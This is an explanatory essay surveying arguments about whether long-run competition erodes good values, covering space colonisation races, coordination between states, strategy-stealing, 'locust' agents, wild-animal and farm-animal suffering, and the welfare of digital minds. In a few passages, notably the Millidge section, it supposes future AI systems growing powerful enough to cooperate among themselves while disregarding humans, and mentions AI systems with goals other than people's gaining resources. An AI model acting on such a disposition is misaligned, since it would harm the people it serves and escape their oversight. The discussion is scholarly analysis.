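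When defence is so strong that attack is hopeless, a group can live as it likes without losing its territory to more competitive neighbours. The foragers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, for example, were safe from farmers until ships could reach them. Distances in space may offer similar protection, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put different groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach.

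Defence protects only what a group already holds. In Hanson's scenario, the colonists compete for stars that nobody owns yet, so they don't need to attack anyone. A strong defensive advantage would therefore not prevent the race, and it would preserve the results. It might even intensify the race, because arriving first would be worth more if the first to arrive could hold a star forever.

### Assadi's lower bound

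Assadi argues that anyone willing to put a probability on each way out can work out a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

With invented values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, this comes to

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct first, the bound falls to 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135.

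The bound depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is certain if all three ways out are missing. Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could otherwise avoid one, which is a weaker claim. Competing groups might happen to want what competition favours, or might keep enough spare wealth to ignore it. If an evolutionary future were only 70% likely without the three ways out, the first figure would fall from 0.15 to 0.105. The true probability could also be well above the bound, because a world government or a treaty might exist and still fail to control competition.

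Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one way out will appear. It doesn't require great confidence in any particular one. Someone who gives each of the three factors in the formula a value of 0.2 gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which is less than 1%. But estimating the factors separately and multiplying them would be a mistake. If states never form a world government because they distrust one another, the same distrust will probably prevent strong coordination too, so the second factor should be higher than if it were considered alone.

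### Does competition between states hurt their citizens?

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe apply the same reasoning to states in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Schaeffer's notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025) set out the argument as MacInnes presented it in a talk. A state's institutions affect both how well its citizens live and how well the state competes, so competition selects among institutions. A new technology that looks harmless can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat their citizens badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the article's line that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

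Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The first steps of its argument are close to platitudes, but the conclusion is not, because it implies that an invention can hurt people even if nobody misuses it. How often this happens depends on which institutions outcompete the others.

History includes cases where the winning institutions also brought benefits. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had a competitive advantage over rival forms of organisation partly because they rationalised their economies, which went with a greater capacity to wage war. Common weights and measures are useful to merchants as well as to armies. Competition also seems to spread inventions. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted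 new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. Citizens benefit from the faster spread of vaccines but may be harmed by the faster spread of surveillance technology.

At the same workshop, Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, replied to MacInnes. According to the organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

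A textbook game, separate from Patell's model, shows how two rivals can keep up such restraint. Each year, each ruler either protects his citizens or squeezes them to pay for weapons. If both protect, each scores 3. If only one squeezes, he scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both squeeze, each scores 1. Suppose each ruler protects his citizens until the other stops, then squeezes them every year after that. Suppose also that the rivalry has a 90% chance each year of lasting another year. A ruler who always protects then scores an average total of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. One who squeezes from the start scores 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, for an average total of 5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 14, so both rulers do better by protecting.

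This arrangement fails if a single year's advantage is enough to conquer the other state, since nobody is then left to retaliate. It is also harder to sustain with more states. If each state has a 95% chance of keeping to it, two states will both do so about 90% of the time, but twenty will all do so only about 36% of the time. And if both rulers start by squeezing their citizens, neither gains by stopping alone, so that is an equilibrium too. Patell's result shows that citizens' welfare could survive competition between two states, but not that it is likely to.

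Another objection to MacInnes's argument is that rulers may squeeze their citizens for resources even without foreign rivals. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the familiar idea that foreign competition drives states to extract more. Leaders also face rivals at home, so they try to maximise their resources however much foreign competition they face. If that is right, a world government would remove the foreign rivals but leave its leaders with much the same reason to squeeze everyone else.

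## Can agents who care about others win a long competition?

In the race to colonize space that Robin Hanson describes, colonists who stop to enjoy what they have found fall behind. But colonists who care about more than speed could race as hard as everyone else and pursue their other goals once the race is over. If this works, a long competition will reward patience and self-control, but not necessarily indifference to others.

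### Race now, enjoy it later

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, imagined two civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy people.

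Their probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. But a probe that can build copies of itself already needs fuel, machinery and an enormous store of technical data, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it by as little as one part in a trillion. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

10^10 × 10^−12 = 0.01 light years,

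which a probe travelling near the speed of light covers in under four days. Meteorites and uneven distances between stars would make more difference than that.

The race ends before such a small handicap can matter, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light years are close enough to reach. Without that limit, even this handicap would be fatal, because the gap would keep growing until the Locusts had surrounded their rivals.

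Hanson's colonists also burn most of what they find to travel faster. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do some of this too, since a little extra speed early can win a great many stars. Near the end, few stars would be left to win, so they would have no reason to burn the last ones. The plan needs a lot of foresight and self-control, though these may be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person.

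### Why saving favours the patient

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general version of the argument. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the resources for. He concluded that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness.

This is easiest to see with money. Some people discount the future, meaning that they count a benefit for less the later it comes. If everyone earns the same return on their wealth, these people will tend to spend more of it now, while people who don't discount will reinvest more and end up with a growing share of the total. Suppose a patient group starts with 1% of all resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. Its resources are to everyone else's as 1 is to 99 at the start, and as e^(0.01*t*) is to 99 after *t* years. It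 therefore holds half of everything when

*t* = ln 99 / 0.01 ≈ 460 years.

After another 460 years, it holds 99% of all resources. A group that started with a millionth would reach half in about 1,400 years.

Patient altruists do not own the world, although they have had plenty of time in human history to acquire it. Christiano thinks this is because people rarely work backwards from distant goals and can't reliably pass their goals on. Children develop their own values. A charitable foundation has to keep hiring, and each new group of staff moves it a little closer to what people in general want. If machines could plan for the very long term and build successors that shared their values, these obstacles would disappear.

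But patience can serve any goal. A dynasty that wants to cover the galaxy with statues of its founder can save as diligently as a charity. Christiano's hope depends on what people want for the distant future. Most selfish desires concern the next few decades, so he expected people's longer-term desires to look more like their stated moral views. He guessed that a future built on humanity's combined long-term wishes might be ten times worse than one built on his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that he was judging mainly from academics and intellectuals.

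Christiano called a factor of ten modest, but by his own standards it would mean achieving about a tenth of the value possible, far short of a near-best future.

Selection for patience may also come too late. After a century, the patient group in the example has grown from 1% of all resources to about 2.7%. If people decide who owns space or lock in a set of institutions within that century, patient people will have little more influence over the decision than they have today.

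*Long Views Are Competitive*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, agrees that our descendants will take longer views but argues that people who care about the distant future should worry more about competition than other people do. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can survive for a year but is less likely to survive for decades. Yet most people who care about the distant future, according to the post, assume that somebody will bring competition under control. The arithmetic above supports the post's concern, since a group that starts with half of all resources will fall to 1% in about 4,600 years if caring about others slows its growth by just 0.1 percentage points a year. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if caring about others barely slows a group's growth, or if the competition ends soon.

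### Stealing a strategy

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its title from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

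Applied to values, the assumption is that an agent with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources, and so has no built-in disadvantage. The two would behave the same way until they used those resources, when one might make people happy and the other might make paperclips.

The proof about noughts and crosses works because both players have the same moves. Agents with different values may not have the same options, since one may refuse to do what the other does. Copying a strategy also requires understanding it, which could be difficult if the rival is much cleverer. Christiano himself has worried that people might hand their resources to AI systems with other goals because doing so seemed sensible at the time.

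The assumption allows people to have others compete for them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith is sure that human workers will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI. But if AI systems worked faithfully for people, human values might still compete.

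### Carlsmith's locusts

In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, Carlsmith argues that even perfectly faithful AI would leave the problem that good values can be a handicap in competition. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander's essay about competitive traps, fails to separate this from a simpler problem, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race or on a lake full of polluting fish farms. Competitors in these cases may find it hard to reach an agreement, but they would all be glad to have one, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help. An agreement is much less useful when good values are a handicap, because the winner may be content with the result.

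Suppose two civilisations are dividing 100 galaxies, a number invented for illustration, and both want to build things in them. If they race, each takes 50 galaxies and burns 40 of them for speed, leaving 10 to build in. If they agree to go slowly, each can build in all 50. But if one of them is instead a "locust", Carlsmith's term in his talk for an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, it counts burning the 40 galaxies as a success and gains nothing from a treaty to spare them.

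Carlsmith says nobody can coordinate with a locust, which seems a little too strong. A locust that wanted to consume as much as possible might accept a border if it expected to lose territory in a war. But it would still burn everything on its own side, and it might reject any border if it cared about speed for its own sake.

The size of the locust's advantage is also unclear. Carlsmith imagines it burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which even an agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would think was crazy. Shulman's Eudaimonians might do this too early in the race, when it could win them many more galaxies. They would have to hold back as unclaimed galaxies ran out, so the locust's advantage would appear mainly towards the end. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics that would settle this.

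### Other ways to lose

Good values might be a handicap even without locusts. An agent who refuses to lie or steal can't fully copy a rival who does both. The winning strategy might also be harmful in itself. If the most competitive economy ran on forced labour, someone who adopted it to free everyone later would first have to enslave many people. Liberal countries have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith warns that this is a small sample of the political systems that might exist.

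People with good values may also have vulnerable dependants. A society that includes human beings has to keep their fragile bodies alive during a war, which a society of machines does not have to do. An agent that does not care whether its successors share its values can skip the work of checking that they do. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whether or not they are better.

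A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that many of these handicaps could also hurt bad agents. A cruel religion might have strict rules against lying, for instance, and a selfish dynasty might have fragile heirs to protect. Carlsmith conceded that he was cheating slightly, because he could choose whichever rival would do best against good values. It would be surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over yours. The practical question is whether a rival with a large advantage ever comes into existence.

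### Keeping locusts out

Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent such rivals from arising, or to stop them from growing strong enough to win. A civilisation could forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values. It could also limit space settlement, reproduction, new technology or the build-up of weapons. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

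These controls could easily be worse than the competition they prevent. A government strong enough to enforce them everywhere could become totalitarian, or could protect whoever was already in charge, as guilds and monopolies do. It might also end discovery and experiment. Someone who votes for such controls may be imagining an ideal version and get a different one. The controls would also be useless against a locust civilisation that had already developed elsewhere, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for us to have such neighbours.

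Carlsmith also doubts that a locust world would be entirely worthless. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit one another, and perhaps consciousness would come with it. Their world might contain a changing variety of creatures, somewhat like nature today. Even so, he thinks unrestrained competition could be very bad, and concludes that the best futures probably require considerable control over it, at least where locusts are concerned.

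Some commenters on Carlsmith's talk thought he was too worried. One thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, and inferred that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. The main reason to expect defence to have the advantage is distance. An attacker has to send its forces across light years, while whoever reached a star first can use a small part of that star's resources to defend it. But the most efficient structures in space might be large and hard to move, which would make them easy targets.

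The 20% figure assumes that locusts take nothing if defence is strong. But they could still race for stars that nobody holds yet. If they won half the stars when defence was strong and all of them when it was weak, the expected loss would be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6,

or 60% of the value. The estimate therefore depends on Shulman's argument about speed as well as on who would win a war.

The comments also raise the danger of vacuum decay, which strong defence would not remove. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to trigger a collapse that destroyed everything it reached. A group with very few resources could then ruin the future for everyone, so somebody would have to police every settlement.

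### Could competition produce good values?

Humans are the product of billions of years of fierce competition, and many of them are kind. At a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge cited this as evidence that competition doesn't necessarily strip away everything of value. He argued that if selection could once produce creatures who value friendship and fairness, it might do so again among competing AI systems.

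Millidge began with plankton, which compete intensely for much the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has displaced the others. When one species becomes common, any other species that can exploit its weaknesses does well, and the common species' advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge thinks political coalitions work in a similar way, because a ruler who grows too strong gives everyone else a reason to unite against him.

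Millidge also thinks selection explains much of human morality. A group whose members help one another can beat an equally large group whose members fight among themselves. Affection holds such groups together, and anger leads people to punish cheats. He extends this to larger institutions, describing liberalism as a social technology that lets people with different beliefs work together. He expects societies of AI systems to face many of the same problems and perhaps to find similar solutions.

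Millidge lists conditions for this to happen, and some of them may not hold. No agent can be stronger than all the others combined, because it could then ignore them. Agents must be able to gain from trade, communicate with one another and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate every consequence of their actions. Millidge sees a rule like "don't steal" as a rough summary of the fact that theft usually goes badly for the thief. An agent that could work out exactly when theft would benefit it would not need the rule.

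Plankton are good evidence that competition can preserve variety, but the variety it preserves may not be valuable. Human cooperation is more relevant, and it also provides the main objection to Millidge. People cooperate mostly with others of roughly similar power. They have treated other animals very differently, and a chicken on a factory farm gains nothing from the trust between the farmer and his bank. If AI systems became as powerful relative to people as people are to chickens, they might be loyal and fair to one another and still have no use for us. Millidge accepts that cooperation among AI systems might not include humans.

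Cooperating for advantage is also different from caring about a friend. An agent that cooperates only for advantage will stop when the advantage disappears, just as a factory owner who guards his machines only because injured workers cost him money would stop if they no longer did. Human affection often outlasts its usefulness, perhaps because it evolved in us and we can't easily remove it. A mind that could redesign itself might remove its affection and cooperate only when doing so was useful. Millidge's argument gives us a reason to expect cooperation in a competitive future, but much less reason to expect concern for those who have nothing to offer.

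### Will values and competition separate?

Shulman and Christiano expect competition to lose its influence over values once agents become capable enough. A far-sighted agent can see when acting on its values now would weaken it later, so it can behave as a more competitive agent would and act on its values later. If it can also ensure that its successors share its values, the mix of values in the world may stop changing, except in favour of patient agents.

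Making sure that its successors share its values may put an agent at a disadvantage, however. An agent that would be happy for almost any successor to inherit its power can try radical new designs without checking them carefully, and can scatter copies of itself widely and let them change. A more careful agent has to test each design and keep its copies under control. Britain lost its American colonies, but they carried its language and many of its legal ideas across a continent. A country that had refused to found any colony that might rebel would have had less influence.

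An agent that is careless about passing on its values also does badly, because it hasn't really spread them if its successors are nothing like it. Selection may therefore favour agents that pass on their values with moderate faithfulness, so that each generation resembles the last but drifts a little. Over many generations, this drift would give competition new variations to select from, and a plan to compete now and help people later might be lost before it is carried out.

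Shulman expected harmful mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer in computers than in living things, because computers can correct errors in their own memory. This is a good answer if a probe only has to carry fixed instructions to a distant galaxy. It is weaker if the probe has to redesign its mind to keep up with rivals, because copying an old instruction accurately doesn't guarantee that a new kind of mind will understand or obey it. Whether agents can keep their values while competing may depend on how much they have to redesign themselves, which may be very little once technology has stopped improving.

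### Which values would spread through space?

Jim Buhler's series of posts *What values will control the Future?* (2023) asks what civilisations that expand through space are likely to care about. One post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that some values help their holders expand more than others do, so, other things being equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the civilisations that grab the most space. This applies to aliens as well as to our own successors. A later post, *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, argues that a wish to reduce suffering is one of the values that would lose, because it forces colonists to make trade-offs that their rivals can ignore.

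The thesis is close to a truism, since values that help people expand will, by definition, tend to spread. Its importance depends on how strong the effect is. If good values slow a space probe by only a trillionth, selection against them will hardly matter. A delay at the start could matter much more, because cautious people might want to think for a long time before sending out any probes.

Suppose a cautious group spends 1,000 years deciding whether to colonise space, while a hasty group in the same solar system leaves at once. If both travel at nearly the speed of light, the hasty group will reach every star 1,000 years earlier. If the hasty group instead starts a billion light years away, the two will meet near the midpoint, and the delay will move the border by only 500 light years out of 500 million, or one part in a million. Selection for haste could therefore be overwhelming among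 groups that start from the same planet but almost negligible between distant civilisations.

The cautious group might avoid the delay by immediately sending out probes with orders to claim stars, leave them untouched and wait for instructions. Shulman made a similar suggestion, that probes could be told to obey messages travelling behind them. But the probes would have to remain obedient for a very long time. The plan also won't satisfy people who suspect that colonising space is a mistake, since the probes would already be on their way before those people had made up their minds.

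Promoting good values now could matter even if selection turned out to be very strong, because competitors adapt mostly to one another and there may be several stable outcomes. For example, a thief does badly among people who have agreed to punish theft, and an honest trader does badly among thieves, so which of them prospers can depend on who was there first. A reader of *Long Views Are Competitive* suggested concentrating on futures with little competition, because a highly competitive future would settle into much the same state whatever we did, but that follows only if there is just one stable state.

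## Does selection favour suffering?

Competition could shape how beings feel as well as what they value. Jim Buhler thinks that civilisations which expand through space may stop caring about suffering, but they might still contain very little of it. Animals are the best place to look for evidence, because natural selection has shaped them for more than half a billion years without anyone directing it.

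### What pain does for an animal

When a cook touches a hot pan, a spinal reflex jerks her hand back before she feels pain. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that the pain is still useful because it teaches her to avoid hot pans. Reflexes work well for simple dangers, but genes can't contain the right response to every situation a complicated animal might meet. Such an animal has to learn and choose, and in Ng's account pleasure and pain keep its choices roughly in line with survival and reproduction.

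Animals that can feel anything will therefore probably feel pain at times. It is much harder to say whether they feel more pain than pleasure. The philosopher Oscar Horta bases his answer on how animals reproduce. A lioness raises a few cubs with great care, but many species produce enormous numbers of young and give them little or no help, a strategy biologists call r-selection. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood, according to figures Ng quotes, and an eastern oyster releases at least 500,000 in one spawning. In a stable population, only two of a pair's offspring survive, on average, to replace their parents.

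*Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (Horta, 2010) concludes that the overwhelming majority of animals die shortly after they come into existence. They starve or are eaten alive, so Horta thinks suffering in nature vastly outweighs happiness. Brian Tomasik's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a similar point about early death but says only that the young "possibly" die painfully. That caution is sensible because, although the death rates are well established, many of a bullfrog's offspring die as eggs, before they can feel anything, and biologists know little about what the rest feel.

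Even so, selection clearly doesn't aim at happiness. Ng imagines an animal that has ten young, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth 2 and the life of one that dies young is worth −1 (both invented numbers), the brood's total welfare is

3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1.

If the same animal had five young and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. Selection favours the larger brood, because three survivors leave more descendants than two.

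### Ng's model

Ng also asked why animals suffer at all. An animal might look for food just as hard if eating felt wonderful and starving felt mildly pleasant, since the gap between the two motivates it. He answered that feelings use energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. Suppose a feeling of intensity *x* requires *x*² units of these resources. A gap of 10 units of feeling then requires 100 units of resources if it consists entirely of pleasure, but only 25 + 25 = 50 if eating brings 5 units of pleasure and starving brings 5 units of pain.

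He then considered a species in which *n* animals fail for each one that survives and breeds. Let *E* be the enjoyment of the successful animal and *S* the suffering of each failing one, and let *C*ₑ and *C*ₛ be what these feelings cost. Ng assumed that selection makes the gap *E* + *S* as large as possible for a fixed total cost,

*C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ.

Making failure more painful costs *n* times as much as it would for a single animal, because *n* animals fail. It is worth doing only while an extra unit of cost per animal adds *n* times as much to *S* as it would add to *E*. In symbols, the best arrangement satisfies

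*nE*′ = *S*′,

where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of cost would buy. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering follow the same cost curve, with diminishing returns. Each failing animal must then suffer less than the successful one enjoys. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness", because animals that are more likely to fail suffer less when they do.

But there are *n* failing animals, and Ng argued from a diagram that their total suffering, *nS*, must be greater than *E*. He called this result the Buddhist Premise. His argument seemed to show that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature under assumptions most economists would accept.

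### The mistake in the model

Twenty-four years later, in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng himself found that the diagram was misleading because a higher failure rate has two opposite effects. More animals suffer, but each suffers less. Either effect can be larger, depending on how steeply the resources a feeling uses rise with its intensity.

Suppose eight animals fail for each one that breeds, and the successful animal gets 512 units of enjoyment. The model then gives these results for three cost curves:

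| Cost of doubling a feeling's intensity | Suffering of each failing animal | Total suffering of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times as much | 256 | 2,048 |
| 4 times as much | 64 | 512 |
| About 2.5 times as much | 1 | 8 |

All three curves satisfy Ng's original assumptions, but total suffering is four times total enjoyment in the top row, equal to it in the middle row and 1/64 of it in the bottom row.

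In general, since *n* = *S*′/*E*′, *nS* is greater than *E* exactly when *SS*′ is greater than *EE*′. These two products are half the slopes of *S*² and *E*². Suffering has the lower cost per animal, so its squared curve will be steeper at that point if the squared curve flattens as cost rises. Ng had assumed only that the unsquared curve flattens, and Groff and Ng know of no evidence about whether its square does.

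Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, because people's senses often work roughly that way. For instance, the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. On this curve too, either suffering or enjoyment can be greater. With eight failures for each success, suffering exceeds enjoyment once the budget for feelings passes about 1.4 of the model's units per animal. Below about 0.8 units, the most efficient arrangement is for failing animals not to suffer at all. Nobody knows how to measure these units in an animal such as a frog, but a larger budget increases suffering relative to enjoyment, so Groff and Ng suggest that animals with more intense experiences may have a worse balance.

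The correction removes one reason for pessimism about nature but gives no reason for optimism. It matters because the original result was influential. Groff (2019) notes in *How much do wild animals suffer* that writers on wild animals often cite several sources for the claim that suffering dominates, all of which cite Ng's 1995 paper.

### What the model leaves out

Groff has said that this kind of argument deserves little weight, and Lukas Gloor agrees in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026). Gloor questions the idea that animals will suffer less from whatever they can hardly avoid. He finds it plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little reason to protect an injured leg, but much less plausible for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but a turtle that survives may need its flippers for 50 to 80 years. Selection could in theory delay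 the ability to feel pain until the dangerous early days are over, but the hatchlings that survive need undamaged flippers from the start.

The model also treats pain as a lesson about success and failure, whereas hunger makes an animal look for food now. An animal that got used to hunger would stop looking, so hunger has to stay unpleasant however common it is. Fear works similarly where there are predators. Other suffering, such as arthritis in an old animal, has no use, but it hardly affects how many offspring the animal leaves, so selection does little to prevent it. Gloor notes that constant bliss is different, because a blissful animal might not bother to eat. That asymmetry is a better reason for pessimism than Ng's diagram, although it doesn't show how common chronic pain is.

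The experience of small animals is the largest unknown. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) cites estimates of about 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouths, a small deep-sea fish. If each ant feels even slightly, the feelings of ants could outweigh those of all mammals combined. Ng proposed that only animals with flexible behaviour are conscious, but flexible behaviour is hard to tell from a complicated reflex. Mogensen also points out that the young of the most prolific species may have such simple minds when they die that they are barely conscious.

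How long animals suffer matters as much as how many suffer. Suppose a pair of frogs has 10,000 young that live long enough to feel something, and two of them survive to enjoy five mildly pleasant years each. The survivors have 3,650 pleasant days between them. If each of the other 9,998 suffers for an hour before it dies, that adds up to about 417 days of suffering, which would have to be almost nine times as intense as the pleasure to outweigh it. If each starves for a whole day instead, the suffering outweighs the pleasure even if it is only half as intense.

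Research on well-studied animals doesn't settle the balance of suffering and happiness either. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that animal welfare science has studied pain and distress more than pleasure. The literature would therefore contain more evidence of suffering even if animals were happy most of the time. The safest conclusion is that enormous suffering can persist under natural selection wherever it doesn't reduce reproduction, but whether suffering exceeds happiness overall is still an open question.

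### Does progress make suffering unnecessary?

People can change how they produce things far faster than animals evolve. In 2017 Ben West, a software entrepreneur, published an argument that had changed his mind a few years earlier. Until then, he had thought the future would probably be bad, mainly because of factory farming.

West starts from the claim that people are generally lazy rather than cruel. They rarely want anyone to suffer, but they tolerate suffering when it comes with the easiest way to get what they want. The most efficient solution to a problem usually doesn't seem to need suffering. A tractor, for example, ploughs better than a mule and feels nothing. As technology improves, people should therefore move towards methods that happen to be painless. Many will also pay a little to reduce suffering, and technology should keep lowering the price. Some shoppers already pay extra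 for chocolate made without slave labour, and no comparable group pays extra for chocolate made with it.

If West is right, the future could contain much less suffering even if people never become kinder, which makes the argument attractive. But it depends on suffering being inefficient, and Buhler thinks West's examples don't show this. People stopped using mules because mules tire, eat every day and can pull only so much. They would have stopped just as quickly if mules had the same muscles but no consciousness. In Buhler's view, people replaced working animals because the animals' bodies were inefficient, and the decline in suffering was a lucky side effect.

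Why machines replace working animals matters a great deal for predicting whether those machines will suffer. If suffering itself is inefficient, we would expect them not to, but if only animal bodies are inefficient, a machine could do the work much better and still suffer.

West replied with the example of quicksort, a very fast way to sort a list. He was fairly confident that quicksort involves no suffering and that a program that suffered while sorting would be slower. He did not know whether this would hold for more complicated programs, and thought Buhler could not be very confident that it wouldn't. This is a fair reply, but sorting a list has never required a mind. Buhler claims only that past efficiency gains give no reason to expect suffering to fall, and doesn't predict that technology will increase it.

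### Farm animals as a test

Farming offers evidence on both sides. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors, cars and lorries had taken over their work. Over much the same period, technology also made it cheaper to produce meat from animals in worse conditions. Chickens once depended on sunlight for vitamin D. When farmers could add the vitamin to feed, they could keep birds indoors for life, and antibiotics allowed them to pack the birds closer together.

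According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the number of chickens killed for meat worldwide has risen from about 6.6 billion in 1961 to more than 75 billion a year, while the human population grew less than threefold. Farmers killed between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish in 2019, by one published estimate. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms.

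Chicken breeding is a particularly good test because breeders have selected directly for efficiency. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 commercial breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one about 4.2 kilograms. Faster growth saves feed but strains the birds' legs. A British study that Mogensen cites found that about 28% of meat chickens had leg problems that probably hurt, and that 3.3% could hardly walk.

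Their parents, the breeding birds, have to live for a year or more and would grow too heavy to stay healthy if they ate freely, so farmers give them only 25–35% of what they would choose to eat. Nobody selected for hunger or lameness, but both came with a trait that saved money, and producers had little reason to remove them.

A meat chicken's life may still be worth living. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk reviewed the evidence and thought that it probably is, but that breeding birds, caged hens and most pigs would be better off dead. Many people find their view of meat chickens hard to believe. Even if it is right, the case is still evidence against the idea that more efficient methods naturally involve less suffering.

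West's main hope for farm animals was cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells. Singapore allowed its sale in 2020 and the United States in 2023, and American regulators have since cleared more products. But by the end of 2025 companies were selling only tiny amounts, and seven US states, including Florida and Texas, had banned or suspended sales. Investment fell from over $1 billion in 2021 to about $140 million in 2024, according to the Good Food Institute, which promotes the industry. Some of the bans came from politicians who wanted to protect farmers, which is a problem for the theory that people choose whatever is easiest.

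Cultivated meat may still become cheap, so its slow start doesn't refute West. But even if it replaced nine-tenths of chicken meat at today's level of consumption, farmers would kill about 7.5 billion chickens a year, more than they did in 1961.

Laws have improved conditions more than new products have. The European Union banned the barest hen cages from 2012, though it still allows larger ones. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, but missed that deadline. California voters banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals in 2018, and the US Supreme Court upheld their law in 2023. By 2024, about two in five American laying hens lived outside cages, up from fewer than one in ten in 2010.

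These gains came from campaigns, votes and promises by large food companies, often against the interests of the cheapest producers. Ng argued that giving crowded animals 50% more space might reduce their suffering enormously for a small rise in the price of meat, and that farmers need not lose permanently if everyone must follow the same rule. People seem willing to pay a little for less suffering, as West supposed, but they pay more readily when a law also binds their competitors.

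### Would digital minds enjoy their work?

Digital minds could make the disagreement between West and Buhler more pressing. A machine that does all the work of a person or an animal might feel nothing, in which case West's argument would succeed. Or it might be conscious, and competition could then affect whether joy or fear motivates it to work.

Much of modern AI learns from rewards, which are numbers that score how well a program has done. Suppose one program receives +1 for success and 0 for failure, while another receives 0 for success and −1 for failure. If each succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks, their totals are +90 and −10. The same behaviour is still best for both, because success scores 1 more than failure in each case. Nobody knows whether such numbers have anything to do with feelings. If they did in some future machine, competition would favour neither happy machines nor miserable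 ones, and a designer who cared could choose happy ones without making them less competitive.

The indifference disappears if a program can affect how long its task lasts. A program that collects a reward at every step can increase its total by carrying on. Programmers who want a machine to reach a goal by the shortest route often subtract a point per step instead, so that it loses fewer points by finishing quickly. If these numbers corresponded to feelings, competition might favour joy in a job that should go on indefinitely and discomfort in one that should end soon.

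Ng's model suggests a different danger if feelings use up resources in machines too. A reliable worker hardly ever fails, so making failure dreadful would take few resources, just as a deafening alarm uses little power if it rarely sounds. Take a worker that fails once for every eight successes. If doubling a feeling's intensity takes about 2.5 times the resources, each failure in the model is 512 times as intense as each success, and total suffering is 64 times total joy. If doubling takes 16 times the resources, total joy is four times total suffering. The model is too crude to predict whether either figure would apply to a machine, but it shows how a worker that usually succeeds could still have a terrible life.

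Carl Shulman, who imagined the race between Eudaimonians and Locusts, asked in 2012 whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. Most people think the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, and Shulman suggested an evolutionary explanation. A predator needs only seconds to end an animal's chances of having offspring, but no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much. If he is right, the greater intensity of pain reflects the dangers our ancestors faced rather than a general fact about minds. An engineer designing minds from scratch would have no reason to expect pain to take less energy to produce than pleasure. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but nobody knows enough about how brains produce either to test it.

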